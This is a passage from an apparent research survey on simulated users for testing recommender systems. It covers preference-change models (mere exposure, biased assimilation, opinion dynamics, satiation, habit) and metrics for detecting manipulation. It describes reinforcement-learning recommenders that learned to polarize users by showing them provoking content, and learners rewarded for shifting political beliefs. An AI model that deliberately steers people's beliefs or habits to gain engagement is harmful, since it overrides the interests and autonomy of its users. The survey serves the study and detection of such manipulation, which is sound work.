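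RecLab also has an oracle recommender, which reads the true ratings and always shows the item with the highest one. It is a useful comparison because it serves the user's present tastes perfectly without planning to change them, although in topics-dynamic every recommendation changes them anyway. The other recommenders also mostly choose the item with the highest predicted rating, and the researchers retrain them after each step on all the data collected so far. Any preference shift in these runs is therefore mainly a side effect of serving current tastes, and the experiments cannot show what a learner with a long horizon would do.

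For one environment, Krauth and colleagues fitted a model to the MovieLens 100K dataset of film ratings and used its parameters for the simulated users, whose tastes stay fixed. Preferences change in the topics-dynamic environment, but the researchers chose its parameters themselves.

### Language models in the role of the user

Newer simulators often replace the choice model with an agent that reads the recommendations as text. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), the agent sees a page of items with titles and short descriptions, and can click on an item for more detail. The environments cover films, games and books from the MovieLens, Steam and AmazonBook datasets, and web shopping from the OPeRA dataset. Researchers can plug in different recommendation algorithms, including random and most-popular ones, which makes it easy to set up a comparison policy. Records of past ratings and purchases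 can help check whether an agent chooses as people did, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its tastes change as people's do.

The state of this environment is the text on the page, which contains no measure of the agent's tastes, so a tester would have to infer any change in them from its later choices. WebSim, the platform in *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), has a similar limitation. For each session it stores recent history, the current page and the recommender in use, and it counts how often each item appeared and was clicked. These records help reproduce an experiment, but they describe behaviour rather than tastes. A tester could interview the agent before and after a session, but its answers would also be language model outputs and might not match its choices.

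A prompt can also limit how a simulated user changes. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) instructs a simulated viewer of online advertisements to swipe past more quickly after repeated exposure, and allows for a recent purchase to leave the viewer wanting either more of the same or nothing further. The instructions describe long-term preferences as stable. Under them, a viewer who clicks should typically report a satisfaction of at least 3 out of 4, and a lower score needs a strong reason, such as an accidental tap or deception. Tying satisfaction to clicks probably makes the viewer more coherent, but it makes the simulator worse at detecting manipulation, where people often click on things they would rather not have seen.

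More realistic users are not always better for testing manipulation. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and proposes simple users designed to probe extreme cases. If a simulated user's tastes are five numbers that change by a known rule, the tester can measure exactly how far the recommender moved them.

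### Which platforms can support a manipulation test

| Environment | What changes in the user | Can recommendations change tastes? | Can a tester read the true tastes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecSim, chocolate and kale | Satisfaction | No | Yes, but they are fixed |
| RecSim, slate environment | Interests, time budget | Yes | Yes |
| RecSim NG, example with moving interests | Interests | Yes | Yes |
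| RecoGym | No configurable change | No | Not relevant |
| RecLab, topics-dynamic | Topic preferences, boredom | Yes | Yes |
| RecLab, MovieLens environment | Nothing | No | Yes, but they are fixed |
| *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* and WebSim | Whatever the agent's replies imply | Possibly | No |
| *Beyond Action Imitation* | Fatigue, recent purchases | The prompt calls them stable | No |

The remaining requirement, a record of the user's path under a comparison policy, takes extra work even on the suitable platforms. Published experiments mainly score recommenders by engagement, ratings or prediction error, so a tester also has to log the hidden preferences. RecSim samples a new user at the start of each episode, so the tester needs to give both policies the same starting users. Where the dynamics include random drift, as in RecSim NG, even two runs of the same policy will leave the user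 in different states. The tester should therefore reuse the same random draws in both runs or average over many users before attributing any difference to the recommender.

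## Preferences that follow exposure and opinions that move

A designer needs a rule for how the simulated user changes. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the designer can borrow one from existing research on psychology and opinions or learn one from data. Different borrowed rules can lead to different predictions about the same user, and therefore about what a recommender gains by changing that user.

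### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more as they see them more often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In a case from 1968, a person completely covered by a black bag attended a course at Oregon State University. The other students were hostile at first and later became friendly.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned this effect into a formula. If *u*ₜ is the user's preferences and *x*ₜ is the recommended item, then

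*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ(*x*ₜ − *u*ₜ)

where γ is between 0 and 1. Each exposure closes a fraction γ of the gap between the user and the item, whether or not the user liked it. The RecSim NG rule for moving interests is the same when the item's quality is 1 and there is no noise.

The evidence for the effect is extensive. A review covered about 200 studies from the first three decades of research, although many used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them. In an experiment closer to recommendation, people saw pictures of invented products, and each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. These results support the direction of change that the formula assumes, but they don't show that tastes in news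 or music move the same way over months. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their models fit data from real recommenders.

In the long run, this user's preferences follow the recommendations. In simulations, a recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating drew the user's preferences to that item, and random recommendations kept them scattered around the average item. A recommender that favoured well-liked items but still varied its choices moved the user's preferences across the whole range of items.

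They then wrote a recommender that exploits this. It chooses only among items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user's preferences has just moved, so it keeps pushing the user further that way. When preferences were fixed, it balanced engagement and diversity worse than the standard method. When preferences followed exposure with γ = 0.1, it did better on both. A tester who looked only at engagement and diversity would therefore prefer the recommender that deliberately changes its users. No learner discovered this policy; the researchers designed it to show that the two measures can miss the problem.

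The same paper gives formulas for operant conditioning, in which users react to surprisingly good or bad content, and hedonic adaptation, in which they return to a baseline.

### Biased assimilation

Under mere exposure, even content that a user hates becomes more attractive with repetition. Under biased assimilation, people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they disagree with. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, took their rule from mathematical work on opinion polarization and applied it to personalized feeds:

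*ũ* = *u*ₜ + η(*x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ)*x*ₜ

The next preferences *u*ₜ₊₁ are *ũ* divided by its length, so the preference vector always has length 1. Item vectors also have length 1. The product *x*ᵀ*u*, called affinity, ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive for items the user likes and negative for items the user dislikes.

Take a user with preferences (0.6, 0.8), an item (1, 0) and a rate η of 0.5.

1. The affinity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the user likes the item.
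2. The update adds 0.5 × 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0), which gives (0.9, 0.8).
3. The length of (0.9, 0.8) is about 1.20. Dividing by it gives about (0.75, 0.66).

The user's affinity for the item has risen from 0.6 to 0.75. A second user, with preferences (−0.6, 0.8), dislikes the same item. This user's affinity is −0.6, so the update adds (−0.3, 0) and gives (−0.9, 0.8). That normalizes to about (−0.75, 0.66), so the second user now dislikes the item more.

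Mere exposure with the same rate makes the opposite prediction for the second user:

| User's affinity before | After one mere-exposure step | After one biased-assimilation step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.75 |

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the recommender keeps showing the item, the user's preferences converge to the item when the starting affinity was positive and to its exact opposite when it was negative. In the example, the first user's affinity reaches about 0.98 after five steps and the second user's reaches about −0.98.

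This makes high ratings very easy to get. An ideal recommender would score 1 at every step by always showing an item that exactly matches the user's preferences. A recommender that shows the first user the same item forever falls short of this ideal by less than one point in total, no matter how long it runs. It only has to find an item the user likes at all, and a short trial of two contrasting items is usually enough. A myopic policy therefore does almost as well as any long-term plan, but it still changes the user's preferences completely.

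Under this rule, a recommender also gains nothing by provoking the user. Showing an item or its exact opposite changes the user's preferences in the same way, because the minus sign appears twice in the update and cancels. If both items are available, the recommender can show the one the user likes, which moves their preferences just as far and gets a better rating.

Dean and Morgenstern expect "mode collapse" across many users, in which each user's preferences converge to the nearest available item and differences between users who started near the same item disappear. They propose rewarding the recommender for keeping preferences where they started. Repeating the nearest item fails because it steadily pulls users away from their original tastes. A random mixture of items can work if the designer chooses the proportions so that the pulls balance at the user's starting point. The guarantee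 requires a varied enough set of items and users who become less sensitive over time. All change counts as failure under this goal, so the recommender would be penalized even for the feed of Italian lessons that the reader had asked for.

### Opinions with a stubborn starting point

Researchers in opinion dynamics study how opinions spread between people. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of other people's opinions and the opinion they started with. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, note that extensive empirical studies support the model. Those studies are about people influencing one another, so applying the model to a news feed is an extrapolation.

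Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, replaced the other people with a news aggregator. The user's opinion *o* runs from −1 to 1, and each article takes a position *p* of either −1 or 1. The opinion changes by

*o*ₜ₊₁ = α*o*₀ + β*o*ₜ + γ*p*ₜ

where the three weights add up to 1. The weight α sets how strongly the user holds on to the starting opinion *o*₀. If α is zero, this is the mere-exposure rule with a single number in place of a list.

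The probability of a click is ½ + ½*op*, a form adapted from *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012). A neutral user clicks on half of all articles. A user at either extreme clicks on every article they agree with and no others. The authors made every headline move the user's opinion, even without a click, so that the user takes in all news evenly and any lasting bias comes from the recommendations.

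The recommender counts clicks for each position, and at each step it shows the position with the better record with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. It has no model of the user and does not plan. In simulations, most feeds settled into showing mainly one position, and the paper derives formulas for the resulting average opinion and click rate. The table applies these formulas to a user who starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05.

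| Recommendations | Long-run opinion | Long-run click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly in favour | 0.60 | 77% |
| Mostly against | −0.30 | 63.5% |

The same user can end up strongly in favour or mildly against, depending partly on chance clicks early on. Either outcome sustains itself because the user then clicks more on the kind of content that changed their opinion. Users with strong starting opinions have only one possible outcome if α is large enough compared with γ.

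Rossi and colleagues found that most simulated users ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with, and that the recommender's click rate rose along with its effect on opinions. More random recommendations reduced both. Extremity and clicks are linked because the click formula makes more extreme users click more. In the simulations, a recommender with no plan still finds and reinforces this link, and the formulas show how large the effect is.

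Other assumptions weaken the result. Davidson and Ye simulated many users who could like, dislike or ignore content with a range of positions, and a recommender that also used viewing time and popularity. Populations that started neutral became more polarized, but those already polarized did not become more so. Offering many different positions had little effect on opinions, and promoting viral content reduced polarization. Curmei and colleagues point out that audits of real platforms have not found effects as strong as theoretical models imply.

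### A learner that provokes its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a reinforcement learner the chance to profit from political polarization. Their recommender chooses 30 posts for each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five kinds of user, each defined by their starting probability of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
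|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random "polarization factor" that is greater than 1 on average. The same happens to a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing posts when they see a left-wing post. These probabilities cannot exceed 0.75, and centrists do not change.

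Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. The study concerned political views, so they assumed that the effect also applies to click rates. They describe their model as greatly simplified. Other evidence is mixed. A 2021 experiment by Levy found that encouraging people to follow news outlets from the other side on Facebook reduced their hostility towards that side, though hostility is a different kind of polarization from a shift in political views.

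The rule creates an incentive to provoke users. Suppose the factor is always 1.1, a number invented for this example. A strong-left user clicks on a left-wing post with probability 0.4 and on a right-wing post with probability 0.1, so showing the right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises the probability of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44. The provocation therefore increases total expected clicks if at least eight left-wing posts follow, but a myopic policy would never choose it because it considers only the immediate click.

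The learner sees only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. For a left-wing user, the policy it learned has three stages:

1. In about the first quarter of the posts, it shows mainly centrist and left-wing content and observes the clicks.
2. In the second quarter, it shows mainly right-wing posts, even though the user rarely clicks on them.
3. In the second half, it shows mainly left-wing posts, which the user is now more likely to click on.

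For right-wing users the policy does the reverse, and for the centrist user it mostly keeps to the content that user already prefers. The researchers tested the policy on 10,000 episodes for each user. They saw the same stages with four new users who were not part of the training.

The designers specified the effect of opposing posts and the centrists' immunity to it, but the learner found the three stages, their timing, and the use of early clicks to tell which side a user was on. It did so from clicks alone, which shows that it can discover a manipulative plan without being told that users can change.

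The researchers did not report the control run that their own definition of tampering requires, in which the user's preferences stay fixed. They compared the policy with random recommendations and with a hand-written baseline that chooses at random for the first third of the episode and then keeps choosing the source with the highest click rate. The policy's stages are still strong evidence of tampering, since it's hard to see why it would spend a quarter of the episode on posts that the user rarely clicks on if those posts had no polarizing effect.

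The baseline earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner arrived at the manipulative policy in repeated training runs even though a safer one was almost as good. But the similar totals also suggest that deliberate provocation added little reward in this environment. The baseline's random stage also provokes users by accident, so the two policies differ less than they seem.

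### Paying a learner to move beliefs

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by that experiment, examines what happens when the operator wants to change users. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Starting beliefs are drawn from two overlapping groups, 55% from one centred at −0.5 and the rest from one centred at 0.3. The recommender chooses among seven content categories, from far left to far right.

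The change in belief depends on *d*, the content's position minus the user's belief, and is proportional to

*d*(1 − *d*²)

The user moves towards the content if the distance is less than 1 and away from it if the distance is greater than 1. For a user at 0.3, a post at 0.8 has a *d* of 0.5 and pushes the user to the right by 0.375 before other factors scale the result. A post at −0.9 has a *d* of −1.2 and also pushes the user to the right, by 0.528. The attraction comes from the bounded confidence model, in which people with similar opinions move closer together, and the repulsion comes from Bail and colleagues. The formula follows a 2020 model by Sabin-Miller and Abrams.

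Sparr scales the change in a user's beliefs by the user's engagement with the platform, which starts at zero and rises with each click, so a new user's beliefs hardly move. Users who rarely click become dissatisfied and may leave. The probability of a click depends on the distance between the content and the user's belief, and Sparr had no real data for setting this probability.

The learner is Apex-DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and collects experience from many copies of the simulator at once. Its input is its recent recommendations and whether the user clicked on them. Sparr trained a separate learner with each of three rewards. One gave a point for any click, another only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, and a "depolarizing" reward only for clicks on the three central categories. Each learner lost a point when a user left. Sparr then tested them on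 the same 1,000 users, along with a random recommender and a hand-written one that finds the user's favourite category and keeps recommending it.

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of users who left | Where beliefs ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% | Little change |
| Hand-written | 0.61 | 20% | Seven narrow clusters |
| Paid for any click | 0.60 | 15% | Peaks near −0.5 and 0.25 |
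| Paid for extreme clicks | 0.59 | 18% | Near −0.8 and 0.8 |
| Paid for moderate clicks | 0.51 | 23% | Mostly near −0.25 and 0.25 |

The learner rewarded for extreme clicks started moderate users on content close to their own beliefs, then showed them more extreme content. It sometimes showed far-left posts to users who leaned right, which pushes a user further right when the post is more than 1 away from the user's opinion. Users in the centre were the hardest to move, and about half of them quit. The learner rewarded for moderate clicks did the reverse, also gradually, showing far-right users right-wing content until they were likely to click on something more moderate.

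The polarization and the need to build engagement first both follow from the experiment's design, because the reward favored moving users to the extremes and the rule lets only engaged users change. The learner discovered that it could move users outwards in small steps without losing most of them. In this simulator, steering users to the extremes lowered the click rate by only one percentage point compared with the learner rewarded for any click. Sparr nevertheless sees the lower click rate and the greater loss of users as arguments against deploying such a system.

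The learner rewarded for any click is the better comparison with Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose learner was also rewarded for clicks. Sparr's learner did not drive users to the extremes. It recommended almost no far-left or far-right content, and no far-right users remained at the end. The likely reason is that in Sparr's simulator, a user at 0.8 is no more likely to click on a perfectly matched post than a user at 0, so a polarized user brings the learner no more reward than a moderate one. In the models of Kasirzadeh and Evans and of Rossi and colleagues, polarized users click more. If Sparr had given polarized users a higher maximum click rate, the same learner would probably have had an incentive to polarize users, even without a direct reward for doing so.

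## Satiation, habit and addiction in simulated engagement

In opinion models, what users see changes what they prefer or believe. Consumption can also change how much more of the same thing they want. A song gets dull after several plays, while checking a feed can become a habit. Satiation favors recommenders that vary what they show, while habit favors those that repeat it, so simulating only one of these effects largely determines which strategy a recommender learns.

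### Boredom that fades

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* treats boredom as a quantity that builds up with exposure and fades with rest. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Here the options are items, and each item has a satiation level *s* that starts at zero. Leaving out random noise, the rules are

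reward for showing the item = *b* − λ*s*

next *s* = γ(*s* + 1) if the recommender shows the item, and γ*s* if it does not

where *b* is the item's base reward, λ is the weight of the penalty for satiation, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that the user retains from one step to the next.

With a base reward of 1, a penalty weight of 0.4 and a retention of 0.5, showing the same item repeatedly earns rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, which tend towards 0.6. Alternating between two such items gives each time to recover, and the reward settles at about 0.87. With three items in rotation, it settles at about 0.94.

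The paper proves that when all items have the same parameters and there is no noise, rotating through them gives the highest total reward over any horizon. A greedy policy, which always shows the item with the highest current reward, produces this rotation without planning, because the item shown least recently always has the highest reward.

Planning helps when items differ. Suppose a favourite item has a base reward of 1.75, another item has a base reward of 1, and both have a penalty weight of 1 and a retention of 0.5. Over three steps, the greedy policy shows the favourite twice, then either item, and earns 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Showing the other item on the second step and the favourite again on the third earns 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. The extra reward comes from letting the user recover from satiation, so if the reward measures enjoyment, the user has no reason to object.

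A recommender can also estimate the parameters from behaviour. The paper's algorithm shows each item many times in a row and records how far the reward has fallen since the first showing. In the first example the falls are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. Each fall after the first is half the previous one plus 0.2, so the retention γ is 0.5. The constant 0.2 equals λγ, so the penalty weight λ is 0.4. The algorithm worked on simulated users who followed the same rules, but a real platform would have to deliberately bore its users to collect such data.

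### Boredom with the sign reversed

The paper leaves brand loyalty, in which an item becomes more rewarding with repeated choice, to future work. Reversing the sign of the penalty gives a simple version of it, and *s* then measures habit. With the same numbers, showing one item repeatedly gives rewards of 1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35, approaching 1.4, while alternating between two items settles at about 1.13. The best policy picks one item and keeps showing it. If the horizon is long enough, that item can be one the user likes less at first, like the political stories in the news feed.

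### Surprise and the return to a baseline

Curmei and colleagues base their operant-conditioning rule on the tendency to repeat behaviour that brought good results and avoid behaviour that brought bad ones. In B. F. Skinner's classic experiment, a hungry rat learned to press a button that released food. In the version for recommenders, the user compares each rating *r*ₜ with an average of past ratings in which recent ones count most:

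surprise = arctan(*r*ₜ − average of past ratings)

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ · |surprise| · (±*x*ₜ − *u*ₜ)

The sign is plus for a good surprise, which moves the user's preferences towards the item, and minus for a bad one, which moves them towards the item's exact opposite. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the rating from the average, which would turn users against anything better than they expected, so the order above follows the paper's explanation instead.

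When the user already likes an item, a bad surprise changes their preference more than a good surprise of the same size. If the preference is 0.8 on a single scale, the item is at 1 and γ is 0.1, a good surprise of 0.5 raises the preference by 0.01, because the user is already close to the item. A bad surprise of 0.5 lowers it by 0.09.

In simulations, this rule made a greedy recommender go through cycles:

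1. The user rates an item above expectations and comes to like it more, so the recommender shows it again.
2. Expectations catch up with the ratings, and the surprise shrinks to nothing.
3. A slightly low rating, caused by noise, counts as a bad surprise and pushes the preferences back.
4. Ratings now fall faster than expectations, so each one disappoints, until the user has almost no preference for anything.
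5. Expectations sink far enough for some other item to surprise the user, and the cycle starts again.

Recommenders that chose partly at random produced milder cycles, which became larger and more frequent the more the recommenders favoured highly rated items. The patterns were similar when the recommender could read the user's true preferences, so estimation errors do not explain them. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological literature they reviewed, and they say the formula may need changing.

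Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after a change. A well-known study by Philip Brickman asked lottery winners and paraplegics about their happiness and found that these life events had made very little difference. The rule is

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ(*ū* − *u*ₜ)

where *ū* is a fixed set of baseline preferences. The recommended item does not appear in it. With a γ of 0.01, about 37% of any preference shift remains after 100 steps if nothing else acts on the user.

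The evidence most relevant to recommendation fits this formula loosely. In one experiment the paper cites, enjoyment of a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening. Satiation would explain that fall equally well, because people heard the song the whole time.

These rules affect how a tester would compare recommenders. Under hedonic adaptation alone, random and greedy recommenders leave the user with the same long-run preferences, so a test that measured only the final preference shift would find no problem with either. When Curmei and colleagues combined hedonic adaptation with mere exposure, users' preferences still moved but stayed closer to their baseline. Under operant conditioning, engagement rises and falls, so which recommender does better may depend on when the tester measures engagement. Curmei and colleagues used only mere exposure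 when they compared a standard recommender with one that deliberately pushes its users. It is unknown whether the second would still do better under the other two rules.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

A recommender can also do harm when the user's preferences never change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay or leave. The paper measures welfare by the deliberate self's preferences.

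The model has four parameters:

- *p*, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- *q*, or "span", is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.

A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self still wants content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as items keep appealing to the impulsive self. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

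expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

A higher *p* makes the session longer and welfare lower. The deliberate self foresees this, and the user doesn't visit if expected welfare is negative. The table applies the formulas to a user with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness *p* | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
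| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

If the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with a welfare of exactly zero, and going slightly past it makes the user quit. A platform running experiments would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, which matches familiar stories of heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

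Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, the average session has ten items and welfare is 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *p* rises to 5/6, the average session again has ten items, but welfare is 5. The platform's operators cannot tell from session lengths alone which change they have caused, even if they want to help users.

Besides moreishness, the gap can come from content that holds people longer because it is slower to give them what they came for, as when a string of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Some moreish content is also more valuable, so engagement and welfare rise together up to a point and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

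The designers assume that the deliberate self's judgment is the one that counts, which in DR-MDP terms means picking one set of ratings over the others. This choice is easier to defend here than in Bob's case, because few people want to scroll for longer than they meant to.

### A user who learns the habit

In the two-self model, the impulse to continue is a fixed property of the content. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a user who acquires the habit by learning. The recommender also learns, and the user and recommender have separate rewards.

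The user combines two kinds of control that researchers in computational neuroscience distinguish. Habitual, or model-free, control uses Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from experience without any picture of how the world works. Goal-directed, or model-based, control learns which states follow which and plans with that knowledge. The user acts on a weighted average of the two estimates:

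value of an action = β × (goal-directed value) + (1 − β) × (habitual value)

A user with a low β acts mostly from habit. The habitual estimate is slow to reflect delayed harms, so a habit can persist after its consequences have turned bad.

The environment has healthy states, neutral states, short and long sessions on social media, "aftereffects" that penalise overuse, and balanced states that allow short sessions with limited penalties. The user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or take an action that the paper labels "drug", which may lead to penalties. A short session has a 50% chance of becoming a long one. The researchers compared users for whom most, some or almost none of the content is addictive. They classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps as healthy if the user followed the best long-term policy, addicted if the user chose short-term rewards too often, and balanced if the user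 alternated between social media and healthy actions. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

| Recommender | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both modules gain a point when the user accepts content and lose one when the user rejects it | Most users susceptible to the content became addicted; users who found little of it addictive gradually left; balanced use was rare |
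| PutIn–PutOut | One module works as in the baseline; the other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use | More balanced use, but many users eventually left altogether |
| PutIn–PutOut with a slower PutIn | The engagement module adapts more slowly | More stable, because the other module could discourage long sessions in time |
| Paired training | Feedback on either module updates both | Balanced use was more stable and addiction fell substantially |

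The results held when the researchers increased the number of content options from 4 to 16. The modules are simple bandit learners that track which content has recently worked best. Combined with the user's own learning, this was enough for the baseline to produce addiction without planning for it.

The evidence for the remedies is weaker. The paper is an extended abstract and gives no addiction rates, so readers cannot judge how large a change "substantially" describes. Livella and colleagues also claim that paired training does not sacrifice engagement. They list the synthetic data and the simplified user among their limitations, and say that addiction persisted under some challenging conditions. Designing a reward for discouraging long sessions also requires knowing in advance which use is excessive.

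### Satiation and habit together

Real users probably experience both habit and satiation. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) starts with a rule that a user's rate of engagement keeps rising as long as recommendations are good enough. Under this rule alone, engagement could rise forever, so the model adds a level of "interest" that runs down with extended consumption. A system trained for long-term engagement can then increase it by interrupting its users.

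Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, put both effects into one equation:

preference for a video = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCT*

where *C* is the logarithm of time spent on the current video and *T* is a discounted total for earlier videos in the session. A larger *b* means faster satiation, and a positive *w* means that earlier watching makes further watching more rewarding. In records from two short-video datasets, *w* came out positive.

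That is weak evidence of habit. The preference score on the left side of the equation is a predicted click rate plus the share of the video watched, so viewing time appears on both sides. People in the mood for videos may also watch more throughout a session, which could make *w* positive even if watching one video did not affect their appetite for the next.

The researchers then trained a language model to simulate viewers, with the fitted equation as its reward. When they reordered the feeds for variety, simulated viewers began to tire after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and *w* turned negative. In rebounding bandits, variety instead keeps the user interested for longer. No real viewers saw the reordered feeds, so the experiment cannot show which model is right. Xu and colleagues add that a platform could use the same simulator to retain adult users by scheduling content so that they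 never reach burnout.

The table shows what maximising engagement favours in each model. The entries for operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation follow from the models' rules; Curmei and colleagues did not train a planning recommender on either model.

| Model | Effect of past consumption | What an engagement-maximising policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Rebounding bandits | Items become less rewarding until they have rested | Rotates items and rests favourites |
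| Rebounding bandits with the sign reversed | Items become more rewarding until exposure stops | Repeats one item, possibly one the user liked less at first |
| Operant conditioning | Surprises move preferences towards or away from items | Probably avoids raising expectations too quickly |
| Hedonic adaptation | None; preferences return to a baseline | Serves current preferences |
| Two selves | None | Raises moreishness until the user is about to quit |
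| Habitual and goal-directed control | Using the platform gains learned value | Keeps offering whatever the user accepts |

### Measurements that would tell the models apart

Ordinary logs are a poor guide to how repetition affects preferences, because a recommender repeats what users already like. To measure the effect, a platform would have to vary repetition at random. If people shown the same kind of item more often then choose it less, satiation dominates; if they choose it more, the cause is habit or mere exposure. Time away from the platform also helps separate satiation from habit, because a satiated user comes back with a renewed appetite, while a habitual user's appetite should have weakened. Under operant conditioning, ratings should swing up and down over time, whereas under mere exposure they should stay fairly steady even when the content changes.

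Applying the two-self model requires information about what people wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they meant to stay and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. In their example, a user who wanted five items and consumed nine has a gap of four, which implies a moreishness of 0.8. They warn against minimising this gap, since it is also zero for a user who never visits. Satisfaction surveys also help when platforms match them to session length. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if moreishness is higher than span and eventually rises if span is higher.

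Platforms can also learn from suggested breaks. These give the deliberate self a chance to decide, so if many users leave as soon as one appears, the content is probably moreish. Another warning sign is a change that lengthens the remaining users' sessions but reduces the number of people who visit.

Unwanted use seems to be common. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, cites research by Reinecke and Hofmann in which more than half of all sessions conflicted with other important goals. Satiation alone would not produce this, because a bored user leaves. A single survey cannot show whether the cause is two conflicting selves or a growing habit, since both lead to sessions that people regret. Following the same users over months could show this, because if the feed stays the same, average session length stays constant for a user with two fixed selves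 but increases for a user who is forming a habit.

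## Judging whether a trained recommender manipulated its simulated users

If a simulated user's tastes respond to exposure, almost any recommender will change them, even one that picks items at random. A change in preferences is therefore not enough to show manipulation. High engagement doesn't rule manipulation out, because a recommender that had completely replaced its users' tastes would still score well if they kept clicking. To judge manipulation, a tester has to compare how the users' preferences developed with some other way they could have developed.

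Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed that the tester first name some preference changes that seem trustworthy, called "safe shifts", and then flag any policy whose effects differ greatly from them. A flagged policy is not necessarily harmful, but it needs a closer look.

### Scoring choices by other preferences

Suppose the user picks item *x*ₜ at step *t* while interacting with the policy under test. The user's preferences at that step are *u*ₜ, and *w*ₜ is what they would have been on the comparison path. The same choice then gets two scores:

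engagement = *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ

comparison score = *x*ₜᵀ*w*ₜ

The distance between the policy's effects and the safe shift is the expected difference between the two scores, summed over all steps. This distance is large when users enjoy what they pick but would not have enjoyed it if they had had the comparison preferences.

In the experiment, each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, from 1 for an exact match to −1 for the opposite direction. If a recommender moves a user from 130° to 270° and then shows an item at 270°, engagement is 1. Scored by the user's starting preferences, the same item is worth cos 140°, or −0.77. If a random feed would have moved the user to 80° instead, the item is worth −0.98 when scored by those preferences.

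The measure can miss a change in preferences because it depends only on the items the user picks. If a user's preference moves from 90° to 130° and the user picks an item at 110°, the item has the same value to the user before and after, so the distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues say that testers could easily substitute another measure.

### Three possible comparisons

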